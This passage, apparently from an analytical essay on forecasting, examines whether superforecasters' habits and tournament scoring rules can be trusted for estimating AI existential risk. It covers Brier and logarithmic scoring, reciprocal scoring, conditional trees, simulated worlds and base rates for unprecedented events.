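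Tournament questions plausibly concern mostly stable systems, but the studies of rationales did not measure this. Karvetski and colleagues sorted their 2019 questions by subject, which is at best a rough guide to stability, since politics includes coups and wars. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock and two co-authors separate stable systems, where negative feedback pushes things back towards normal, from unstable ones, where positive feedback can quickly carry them out of control. They propose that forecasters practise telling the two apart in simulated worlds, rather than assuming that good forecasters already can. These worlds would include climate models that stay close to the long-term trend and others that imply exponential change.

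### Two forecasters

An example with invented numbers shows how a tournament could select for a habit that later does harm. Forecaster A starts from the status quo and gives every event a 5% chance. Forecaster B is more willing to expect change and gives every event a 20% chance. Some questions are about stable systems, where 5% of the events happen, and the rest are about unstable systems, where 30% happen.

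Someone who says *p* about events that happen with frequency *q* has an expected Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The *q*(1 − *q*) term applies to everyone, even a perfect forecaster, so whoever is closer to *q* has the better expected score. The midpoint between 5% and 20% is 12.5%, so A, who says 5%, does better whenever *q* is below 12.5%.

The table gives the expected scores, including those of a third forecaster, C, who can tell the two kinds of question apart and forecasts 5% for one kind and 30% for the other.

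| Forecaster | Stable questions | Unstable questions | Nine stable to one unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 5%) | 0.0475 | 0.2725 | 0.0700 |
| B (always 20%) | 0.0700 | 0.2200 | 0.0850 |
| C (5% or 30%) | 0.0475 | 0.2100 | 0.0638 |

In a tournament where 10% of the questions are unstable, A beats B comfortably. A researcher who read their rationales would correctly find that starting from the status quo was associated with accuracy in that tournament. If 30% of the questions were unstable, A and B would tie and the researcher would find no link, which is attenuation. Above 30%, B wins and the link is inverted, even though A forecasts in the same way throughout and only the mix of questions has changed.

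So A can win a tournament even when A does worse than B on more than a quarter of the questions. Anyone who then took A's advice about an unstable system because of A's excellent track record would be asking the wrong forecaster.

The example is unfair to real superforecasters, who don't give the same answer to everything. Many of them presumably resemble C, and a tournament rewards C, though slowly. C's forecasts differ from A's only on the unstable questions, and C needs about 54 of those for the average lead over A to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for distinguishing a real difference from luck. If one question in ten is unstable, the tournament needs about 540 questions, more than the 481 in the Good Judgment Project data that Karvetski and colleagues used. C also needs to have learned to recognize unstable questions, which is much easier once some have resolved.

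### Habits from calm years

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, made an informal version of this argument before most others did. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) says that excellent forecasters have "an imperfect fit for long-term questions" because they may have picked up habits that are good in the short term but bad in the long term. His main example is the rule that things will change more slowly than you think. This works well for the next few months, but people who overestimate what they can do in a week also tend to underestimate what they can do in ten years.

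Sempere thinks this is especially insidious when forecasters know that an intuition works but not where it came from. A forecaster who knows that they say "no" because most tournament questions close within a year can stop doing so when a question closes in 2100, but one who just feels that dramatic things don't happen has no reason to set that feeling aside. He also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of comparative technological stagnation, much as startups adapted to low interest rates.

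He illustrates the danger of always predicting no change with a world that has a 2% chance of a pandemic or other large catastrophe, which he takes to mean one every 50 years on average. By the time one occurs, he says, people who have been predicting 2% will have a worse record than those predicting roughly zero.

This is true until the catastrophe happens but, under the Brier score, not afterwards. Suppose it happens in year 50. Over the first 49 years, the 2% forecaster gets a penalty of 0.0004 a year, about 0.02 in total, while the 0% forecaster gets none. Year 50 adds 0.96 to the 2% forecaster's total and 1 to the 0% forecaster's. The 2% forecaster then has a slightly better total, 0.98 against 1.00. Under the logarithmic score, the 0% forecaster's penalty in year 50 is infinite, so no later forecasts can make up for it.

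The correction doesn't solve the problem for tournaments, though, because they don't run for 50 years. In a four-year tournament, there would be a 92% chance of no catastrophe, and a forecaster who said 0% every year would then finish ahead of one who gave the correct probability. Selecting forecasters on short records therefore favors those who ignore small risks, even under a scoring rule that in theory rewards honesty. But their advantage is only 0.0004 a year, which results on ordinary questions would normally outweigh, so tournaments are more likely to leave this fault uncorrected than to cause it.

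Expecting trends to continue may also mislead forecasters. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that extrapolating past progress is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level, but works much worse for tasks they do very badly or not at all. Most of AI's future economic value should come from that second group, so a forecaster who only extrapolates will badly underestimate the pace of change. If that is correct, extrapolation helps with some questions about AI and misleads on others. Its errors would predictably be underestimates, so the argument implies that the habit reverses rather than just weakens.

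Sempere describes his own group, Samotsvety, as relatively bullish on AI transforming the world, while the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for its tournament were more bearish. This disagreement between successful short-run forecasters suggests that habits learned on short-run questions don't inevitably push people towards low estimates. The estimates also seem to depend on who happened to be in each sample.

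### Which habits could reverse

The argument applies to some tournament habits much more than others. If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of the unavoidable *q*(1 − *q*), the square of their bias (the gap between their average forecast and *q*), and their noise (the variance of their forecasts around that average).

Starting from the status quo affects bias by lowering forecasters' estimates of how likely change is. This makes forecasts more accurate if people would otherwise expect too much change, and less accurate if they would otherwise expect too little. A habit that shifts forecasts in one direction can therefore become harmful when the bias it corrects is absent or reversed.

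The benefit of reducing noise can't reverse in the same way, because random scatter makes a forecast worse on average whatever the true probability is, under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Less noise accounted for over half of the Good Judgment Project's gains, so a large part of what made superforecasters accurate should do no harm on a question about 2100. But it may also do very little good. Scatter with a standard deviation of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to a Brier score, while wavering between 0.1% and 0.7% adds only about 0.00001. The benefit therefore shrinks at very low probabilities, at least as the Brier score measures it. The one real danger of low noise is that a group with a shared bias and very little scatter looks impressively consistent.

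Weighing opposing views, one of the two best-supported habits, also fits the argument for reversal poorly. Someone who takes both sides seriously will usually end up further from 0% and 100%, which would tend to raise a very low estimate of extinction risk. Using comparison classes can push an estimate up or down, depending on the cases a forecaster picks. The argument for reversal therefore applies mostly to the status-quo habit and the related habits of expecting slow change and distrusting new causes, all of which already had thinner tournament evidence behind them.

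### Telling 0.38% from 3%

If 3% is the right figure for each of a long list of independent risks, someone who always says 3% beats someone who always says 0.38% by an average of only about 0.0007 per question on the Brier score, so little that chance could outweigh it over hundreds of questions. The forecaster who said 0.38% does better by about 0.0009 each time an event doesn't happen, while the one who said 3% does better by about 0.05 each time one does. The difference between their scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.009 per question, thirteen times the average gap. The standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 680 questions. After 100 questions there would still be a 19% chance that at most one event had happened, in which case the forecaster who was wrong by a factor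 of eight would have the better score.

Switching to the logarithmic score reduces the number of questions needed only to about 390. Its expected gap is 0.036 per question, more than fifty times the Brier score's, but its scatter is also larger, at about 0.36. When each of two people gives the same forecast on every question, both rules amount to comparing the number of events that happened with a threshold, so changing the rule changes only the threshold. The lower forecast wins under the Brier score if fewer than 1.69% of the events happen, and under the logarithmic score if fewer than 1.27% do.

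The logarithmic score does change the incentive. A forecaster competing for a prize has no practical reason to care about 0.0007 but some reason to care about 0.036. Tetlock and his co-authors recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risks partly for this reason.

They resist the further step of penalizing underestimates more than overestimates, which some people worried about these risks would like. Such a rule would reward forecasters for exaggerating. In their view, forecasters should report what they believe, and policy-makers should then decide how much more they fear a missed catastrophe than a false alarm.

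Nobody has 700 independent risks comparable to AI extinction on which to run this test, or even 390. Prizes also give forecasters no incentive to predict extinction, because they would be dead if they were right. Sempere makes a similar point about questions that resolve after AI has transformed the world. If the question is whether we will all become unimaginably rich, the profitable answer is "no", since the winnings would hardly matter if the answer turned out to be "yes". The XPT's reciprocal scoring avoided this problem, but it removed the link between forecasters' scores and what actually happens.

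So tournament scores provide almost no information about who is good at telling a 0.38% risk from a 3% one. This supports attenuation fairly directly, because selecting people by their scores will select for that skill only to the extent that it accompanies skill on ordinary questions. It doesn't support inversion, because the scores would also fail to reveal a forecaster who habitually said 3% about risks of 0.38%.

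### People who call the crash

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that people who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. They used a formal model, two lab experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of professional economic forecasters. Their finding is some evidence against relying on people who foresaw the last big surprise to predict the next one.

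Denrell's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) reported that the analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst record of anyone. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts for interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecast in the last period by predicting high inflation when the consensus was low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

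The explanation is mostly statistical. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information will seldom predict one, as Fang says in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. People who overreact to whatever signal they have will often predict extremes and sometimes be right.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a quantity varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters see a signal equal to the true value plus random error with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is half the signal, because half of the signal's variance is error. The careful forecaster reports that half, while the overreacting forecaster reports the whole signal. The true value is above 2 about 2% of the time. In those cases, the overreacting forecaster predicts a value above 2 about 64% of the time, and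 the careful one only about 6%. Yet across all cases, the overreacting forecaster's average squared error is twice as large.

Having predicted one shock, such as the financial crisis or a sudden jump in AI capabilities, is by itself weak evidence that someone's next warning should be believed, and so a weak reason to replace superforecasters with that person. Denrell thinks even two such successes are more likely to reflect luck than skill.

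But the finding doesn't show that low estimates of AI risk are correct, and it is less relevant to the dispute than it first appears. The survey asked economists for a single number, which doesn't show how likely they thought an extreme outcome was. In the toy example, the careful forecaster almost never predicts an extreme but could still give an accurate probability of one if asked. Most people who worry about AI are giving a probability of this kind. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% expects it not to happen, and so isn't making a bold prediction in Denrell and Fang's sense. Their data also come from forecasts of interest rates and inflation over three years, so they show what works on a mix of questions much like a tournament's, where critics already accept that caution improves accuracy.

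Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), however, argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public tends to grade forecasters only after a disaster, which rewards those who always predict one. In their simulation, an ideal forecaster knows everything that can be known about a quantity in advance, while an "extremist" has the same knowledge but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. If only the highest 5% of outcomes count, the extremist does better, with an error of 1.16 against the ideal forecaster's 1.35.

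A critic could therefore easily manufacture evidence that these habits make forecasts worse by collecting famous surprises that cautious people missed, and a defender could collect false alarms to suggest the opposite. Grouping cases by the probability forecasters gave avoids this problem. One can then check whether all the events given a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time, but nobody has enough such forecasts of catastrophes to do this.

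### How much weight to give superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, who works on AI risk, thinks that superforecasters' opinions about AI should barely change other people's estimates. He gives four possible reasons to defer to someone: they have a good record in the exact field, they come from a group strongly selected for being right about it, they consistently make sound arguments, or they are honest and much smarter than you. He would defer to mathematicians about mathematics, because the field checks its claims and weeds out people who get them wrong.

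In his view, superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. He thinks they have predicted AI progress badly. The record and later evidence can settle whether they have better than argument can. He also thinks selection in tournaments is much weaker than in mathematics or physics. The superforecasters he has talked to seemed sensible but not very knowledgeable about AI, and they relied mostly on outside-view arguments, such as how rarely new technologies cause extinctions.

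That is an argument that the habits weaken. Larsen's four conditions would at most justify giving someone's opinion no weight, and nothing in them would justify treating it as evidence for the opposite.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also works on AI risk, agrees that people overrate superforecasters. He thinks the limits of their skill depend more on how specialised and complex a question is than on how far off it is, which is the explanation many people give. Nobody would ask a superforecaster rather than a grandmaster for the best move in a chess position, even though the game will be over within hours. Similarly, a grantmaker deciding whether to fund an organisation is forecasting how the grant will turn out, and Lifland expects the grantmaker to do this better than a superforecaster would. He places geopolitics near one end of a spectrum and chess near the other, and isn't sure where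 long-term questions about AI belong.

Lifland's view leads to a different prediction from Sempere's. If distance in time is the problem, the habits should work well on AI questions that resolve within a year. If specialised knowledge is the problem, superforecasters should lose their advantage even on short-run technical questions, but might keep it on long-run questions about subjects such as national borders. Lifland's view also gives little support to the claim that the habits reverse. A superforecaster loses to a chess grandmaster for lack of chess knowledge, and a habit of looking up how often similar positions were won would do no harm.

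Lifland guesses that 30 to 60% of people working full time on AI safety would become superforecasters if they put in the hours. If so, we can learn little from the superforecaster title about how the two camps differ. The guess is very rough, and nobody has tested it.

A former employee of the forecasting website Metaculus made a harsher criticism, saying that many professional forecasters they had asked about AI risk had hardly heard the arguments and showed no interest in them. Someone had already replied to this complaint that the forecasters might simply disagree. Each explanation could be true of some forecasters, but the complaint doesn't fit the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, who knew their opponents' arguments well.

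The best reply to Larsen came from a critic who argued that nobody could pass his test. A forecast about AI catastrophe depends on technical progress, regulation and how quickly businesses adopt new systems, and nobody has a proven record in all three. An "expert" on such a question is often a person with strong inside views about part of it. If nobody can check who is right, that weakens the insiders' claims as well as the superforecasters', and the average of several partly independent opinions is probably better than one person's theory. The critic accepted that poor predictions about AI should count against superforecasters, but asked by how much. Someone who outperforms them on some AI questions isn't necessarily right about everything else, and communities worried about AI have their own groupthink.

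I would put the balance of this exchange somewhere short of Larsen's position.

Superforecasters are willing to consider both sides, and their judgments contain little random error. These strengths should carry over to questions about AI, so their opinions on those questions deserve some weight, though much less than their record on elections would suggest.

### Assuming what is in dispute

The same critic said Larsen was reasoning in a circle by using his own views about AI to judge the superforecasters' reasoning poor, then using that judgment to dismiss their disagreement with those views. Larsen admitted relying on his own views but denied that this was a fault. He argued that the quality of people's arguments is a proper basis for deciding whether to trust them, and that nobody can assess an argument without using their own judgment. He also said that he wasn't rejecting base rates and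 that the dispute was over which one to use.

A participant in the online discussion *Are very low p doom estimates epistemically justifiable* approvingly quotes Rafael Harth's remark that past observations don't automatically make it likely that a pattern will continue, and that "you just have to do the hard work of comparing world models". That is a fair objection to assuming, without argument, that the status quo will continue. Harth is right that everyone has to make this comparison, including the sceptics, who judge the arguments for catastrophe to be weak. But the two camps already disagree about how the world models compare, and his remark leaves that disagreement in place.

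The formal argument for inversion has the same gap. Forecaster A's habit does harm only when more than 12.5% of the events happen. Likewise, a habit of giving low estimates does harm on AI catastrophe only if the true risk is high enough, which is what the two sides dispute. Using inversion to show that the risk is high therefore assumes the conclusion.

How high the true risk must be for these habits to mislead depends on the scoring rule. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the final median forecasts of existential catastrophe were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. The concerned group's forecast is better only if the true risk is above about 10% under the Brier score, or above about 4.2% under the logarithmic score. At a true risk of 5%, the sceptics' habits would therefore count as helpful under the Brier score, which tournaments use, and harmful under the logarithmic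 score, which Tetlock and his co-authors recommend for this kind of question.

A weaker version of the argument avoids the circularity, because it needs only some doubt about whether the habits carry over. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics' reasoning works here, which would make the risk 0.12%, and a 10% chance that the concerned group is right, which would make it 20%. Their overall estimate should be 2.1%, more than seventeen times the sceptics' figure. With only a 1% chance that the concerned group is right, it should be 0.32%. Someone whose final estimate is 0.12% can give the concerned group at most a 0.6% chance of being right, even if they think there is no risk otherwise, and that is a lot of confidence to place in habits learned on questions about treaties and missile tests.

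The sceptics reply that doubting one method is no reason to adopt the opposing camp's number. If their habits fail on this question, the right figure could be 20%, but it could also be 1%, and the resulting estimate depends heavily on which alternative a person imagines. Sempere suspects that the correct hypothesis about AI is probably missing from everybody's list, and points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worried about advanced AI for years, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He still thinks that giving up on forecasting would be a mistake, since alternatives such as scenario planning may require even more assumptions about the future and may provide no way of noticing when every scenario is wrong.

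## The case that no habit has been validated, and proposed tests

A third position is that nobody knows how well the tournament habits perform on questions about 2100, though both their defenders and their critics claim to know something about it. Researchers could link the use of comparison classes to accuracy because hundreds of questions about elections, treaties and missiles had resolved, but no question about human extinction has. If this position is right, a forecaster's attachment to the status quo is not a reason either to trust a low estimate of AI risk or to raise it.

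### Three ways to justify a number

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest argument for this position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think forecasters can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust their judgment. In their view, all three fail for AI.

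Past cases are a good guide when the process that produced them resembles the one that will produce the event being forecast. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is accurate enough to sell insurance. A Greek exit from the eurozone, one of Tetlock's examples, is harder to classify, because it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI a far harder case, because they think none of the things people have compared it to (animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents) helps to predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

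A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. But AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates rest on much less certain assumptions than the asteroid estimates do, and they don't address loss of control.

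That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. A quarter of the AI experts in the XPT put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models behind these numbers, only speculation anyone might offer. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

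They don't hold to this position consistently. They say that anyone who does use the XPT numbers should give more weight to the superforecasters' than to the AI experts', because trained forecasters have done better than subject experts in the past. But that record comes from other kinds of question, and they have just argued that skill on those doesn't carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that, because the risk is uncertain, governments should also check that their policies would be good if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify doing so. That is a principle about legitimate government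 and has no bearing on how large the risk is.

### How long a track record would take

Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to argue that nobody can measure skill on rare events. F reports the true probability of every event. G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion for the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks.

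These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, so luck in which events happen outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and the number needed would fall to roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, about 1,000 of them in that range. A tournament that asked only about events in that range would need only those 1,000. That is far more existential risks than anyone could list, but a tournament could feasibly ask that many questions about rare events in general, such as bank failures.

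Narayanan and Kapoor also say that scoring is much more sensitive to underestimates of small risks than to overestimates, because the logarithmic penalty for saying zero is infinite. This is true of zero but not of the numbers in dispute. Suppose the true probability of every risk on a long list is 0.38%. Someone who always says 3% will trail someone who says 0.38% by two standard errors after about 190 questions under the logarithmic score, or about 90 under the Brier score. If the true probability is 3% instead, the person who says 0.38% will trail by that much only after about 390 questions under the logarithmic score, or 680 under the Brier score. An eightfold overestimate is therefore easier to detect than an eightfold underestimate, though the shortage of questions makes both hard to detect.

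### Whether tail probabilities are worth having

Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2020), a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks people shouldn't manage such risks with forecasts. His main example is pandemics, which are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the harm. He calls the use of yes-or-no forecasts for such risks the superforecasters' "masquerade". He developed the argument with Bar-Yam and Cirillo in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020).

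The mathematical core is simple. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that an event does more than *x* amount of harm. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected harm from events above a threshold *K* as

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

The first term is the probability of crossing the threshold times the harm at the threshold. The integral adds the harm beyond it. In the standard fat-tailed case, *P*(*x*) is proportional to *x*^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail, and the integral equals the first term divided by α − 1. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people. If α is 2, the expected number of deaths from such a war is 200,000. If α is 1.1, the expected number is 1.1 million, although the forecast and its score are the same. Taleb and his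 co-authors put α for pandemics and wars below 1, where the formula gives an infinite answer.

This is a good reason not to treat the probability of crossing a threshold as a measure of harm. It applies to the XPT's question about AI catastrophe, where the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of nearly everyone both count as a yes. It matters much less for the extinction question, because the death toll can't exceed the number of people alive, so integrating over the size of the harm adds almost nothing. Taleb's preferred tool, extreme value theory, estimates the shape of the tail from past events, but there have been no AI catastrophes.

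Taleb advises demanding "evidence of no harm" when survival is at stake. He argues that more uncertainty makes the decision easier, just as a passenger with doubts about the pilot gets off the plane.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that nobody can treat every threat this way. Governments have to decide which protections to pay for, and choosing requires at least a tacit judgment of how probable each threat is. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider could veto them. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if early warnings had raised the probability of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%.

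They also distinguish accuracy from willingness to raise an alarm. In an illustration loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats wrongly flag 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 84% of the real threats, superforecasters would have to wrongly flag 50% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters 67%. Policy-makers can choose how many false alarms to tolerate, and better forecasters let them catch more threats for the same number of false alarms.

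Taleb and his colleagues reject this attempt to make the two approaches complementary. If a distribution becomes more skewed, the chance of crossing a threshold can fall while the expected harm rises, so skill at predicting whether the threshold will be crossed is no evidence of skill at predicting the harm. They also ask whether refining the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

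I think Tetlock, the leading researcher on forecasting tournaments, is right that setting priorities requires probabilities, though rough ones will often do. But needing a probability doesn't mean anyone can supply a good one. In 2022, he and his colleagues agreed with critics that nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work for tail risks, and they expected the benefits to fall towards zero as events become rarer.

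More recent work partly supports Taleb on a related point. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors appear to be very fat-tailed. His simulations show that averages of such samples may not converge, so adding more experts may not help. This is a bigger problem for predicted quantities such as death tolls than for probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, or for medians, which the XPT reported.

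### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of usefully forecasting existential risk, and they propose several fixes. The main question for the dispute about habits is whether any of these fixes could reveal feature inversion, the reversal that some critics suspect.

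The fix they rely on most is reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. Organisers can therefore score forecasts about 2100 within days.

Forecasters rewarded for matching one another might all settle on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win only if their answers match. All three could say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If they know that one of them always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, the other two can win only by doing it too.

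In a June 2021 experiment, researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions about outcomes at the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group's prizes didn't depend on their answers. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

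That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. It worked as a substitute for scoring against actual outcomes because the 17 superforecasters on the panel were more accurate than the other participants on those questions. The dispute is over whether superforecasters are also more accurate about AI catastrophe.

The method's mathematical model shows why it can't expose an error that the whole panel shares. Each forecaster receives a signal equal to the truth, θ, plus independent random error, and wants to be close both to the truth and to the average forecast. The best strategy is then to report the signal. If every signal also contains the same hidden error, *b*, every forecast and the average shift by *b*, so everyone gets the same score as if *b* were zero.

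A forecaster who discovered the error would lose money by fully correcting it. If she gives weight *a* to the truth and the prize has weight π, her best report is θ + *b*π/(*a* + π), so a bigger prize moves her report closer to the shared error. The method can therefore make a harmful habit look like skill, as well as miss feature inversion. If a habit led most of the panel to underestimate AI risk, people with that habit would predict the panel better and so score higher.

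This makes one of the XPT's main findings hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI. They may have been better forecasters, or they may just have thought more like the people they were predicting. Real outcomes haven't supported the first explanation so far. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk.

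*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* acknowledges that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". Narayanan and Kapoor add that the XPT's published medians now give future participants an obvious number to converge on, even if they have learned nothing new.

Its remedy is to ask every long-run question twice, once about the outcome and once about other people's forecasts. After the outcomes are known, researchers can check whether people who predicted their peers well also predicted events well. If that correlation turned negative at longer horizons, it would be evidence of inversion. The XPT includes questions for 2030 and 2050 that could be used this way, but none of them can show whether low estimates of extinction risk were right.

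### Questions that would change people's minds

A conditional tree breaks a distant question into earlier events that should change the answer. To choose those events, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose an evidence ratio. For a possible event A and a final outcome X, it is

|mean *p*(X if A) − mean *p*(X if not A)| ÷ (ε + average standard deviation of the forecasts on the two branches),

where ε is a constant in the denominator. The ratio is high when A would move the average forecast a lot and forecasters largely agree about what each result would imply.

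Their AI example begins with whether AI will score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a set of programming problems. If it does, the tree gives a 45% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2045. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. The chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 is 20% if both happen, 8% if only the APPS score is reached, 5% if only the rapid growth occurs, and 1% if neither happens.

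With these invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 13.4% if AI passes the programming test and 1.4% if it fails. If forecasts on each branch had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the evidence ratio would be about 12/5, or 2.4. In a contrasting tree, the first question is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series. The later probabilities are the same whether or not they win, so the ratio is zero.

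The weakness is that the ratio measures what forecasters think an event would imply, and it also rises when they agree more. If their standard deviation fell to two points because they shared the same habits, the ratio would rise to 6 without the question becoming more informative about the world.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built trees for AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of AI extinction by 2100. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

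A question counts as "informative" here if the eight superforecasters expected its answer to change their minds. The study's measure also depends on how likely they thought each event was, so an event that would transform their views scores low if they consider it nearly impossible. Someone who wrongly dismisses sudden change will therefore see little value in watching for signs of it. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, such as AI causing large-scale deaths, and were less interested than the experts in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI (making it pursue the goals they intend). The study can't show why, because it had too few people and because all of its experts were worried about AI while all of its superforecasters were fairly sceptical.

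The trees will become a better test once we know which events happened. Researchers plan to check from 2030 whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. This could identify people who update too little by their own standards, and show whether people with certain habits do worse at predicting the intermediate events. Metaculus has opened some of the questions to the public in *Conditional Trees: AI Risk* (2024), a series that runs until 2100.

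### Practice in simulated worlds

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose simulated worlds, some damped and some prone to runaway change, that could test for inversion most directly. Practising in them is meant to build "cognitive ambidexterity", which the proposal defines as adapting quickly to worlds that do or don't fit a person's expectations. Participants would also practise giving probabilities below 1%, and consistency checks would catch mistakes such as judging war less likely over the next three years than in each of those years.

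A simulation avoids the shortage of questions. Its designers can run the same world 100,000 times, find that a collapse happens in, say, 3% of runs, and compare a forecast of 0.38% with that true probability, without waiting for hundreds of separate risks to resolve. They could also score forecasters' rationales for the features that Karvetski and colleagues measured. If rationales that started from the status quo accompanied accurate forecasts in the damped worlds and inaccurate ones in the runaway worlds, the designers would have observed feature inversion and would know exactly when it occurred.

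But the result would depend on which worlds the designers built. Defenders of the tournament habits could accept that these habits fail in a runaway world but deny that AI development resembles one. Training might also fail to carry over to real questions. According to the proposal, a century of research has shown how difficult such transfer is. The best use of simulation is probably to learn whether forecasters can tell the two kinds of world apart before the runaway starts. The proposal describes this as a more ambitious programme than an earlier IARPA project on counterfactual forecasting that cost tens of millions of dollars.

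### Short-run events as stand-ins

The remaining proposal is to score forecasters on near-term events that serve as surrogates for the distant outcome. Researchers would choose several early-warning signs, each related to the long-run risk but not too closely related to one another. Because accuracy falls as forecasts extend further into the future, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suspect that a series of forecasts five to ten years ahead may be more useful than a single forecast for the century.

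They cite economists who have used short-run results to estimate how childhood programmes affect people as adults. Economists can check such a method against the outcomes of children who have already grown up. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, so the choice of surrogates depends on theories about how a catastrophe would happen, and the two camps disagree about those theories.

Surrogates can reveal some failures. If forecasters who expect slow change repeatedly underestimate AI progress, we have reason to distrust their longer-range forecasts too. Success is harder to interpret, because a forecaster who always predicts little change can keep an excellent record until a large change happens, as in Sempere's pandemic example.

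## Base rates and reference classes for events without precedent

Accurate forecasters tend to start by asking how often an event has happened before. Human extinction has never happened, but that doesn't make its probability zero, just as seeing three sunrises doesn't make a fourth certain. Forecasters have to estimate the probability from a run of non-events, and their estimate depends much more on which non-events they count than on the arithmetic.

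### Counting the years in which nothing happened

The best-known method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing the event, and that before any evidence, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* trials without the event, the chance that the next trial also passes without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A forecaster would get the same fraction by adding two imaginary trials to the real record, one with the event and one without it.

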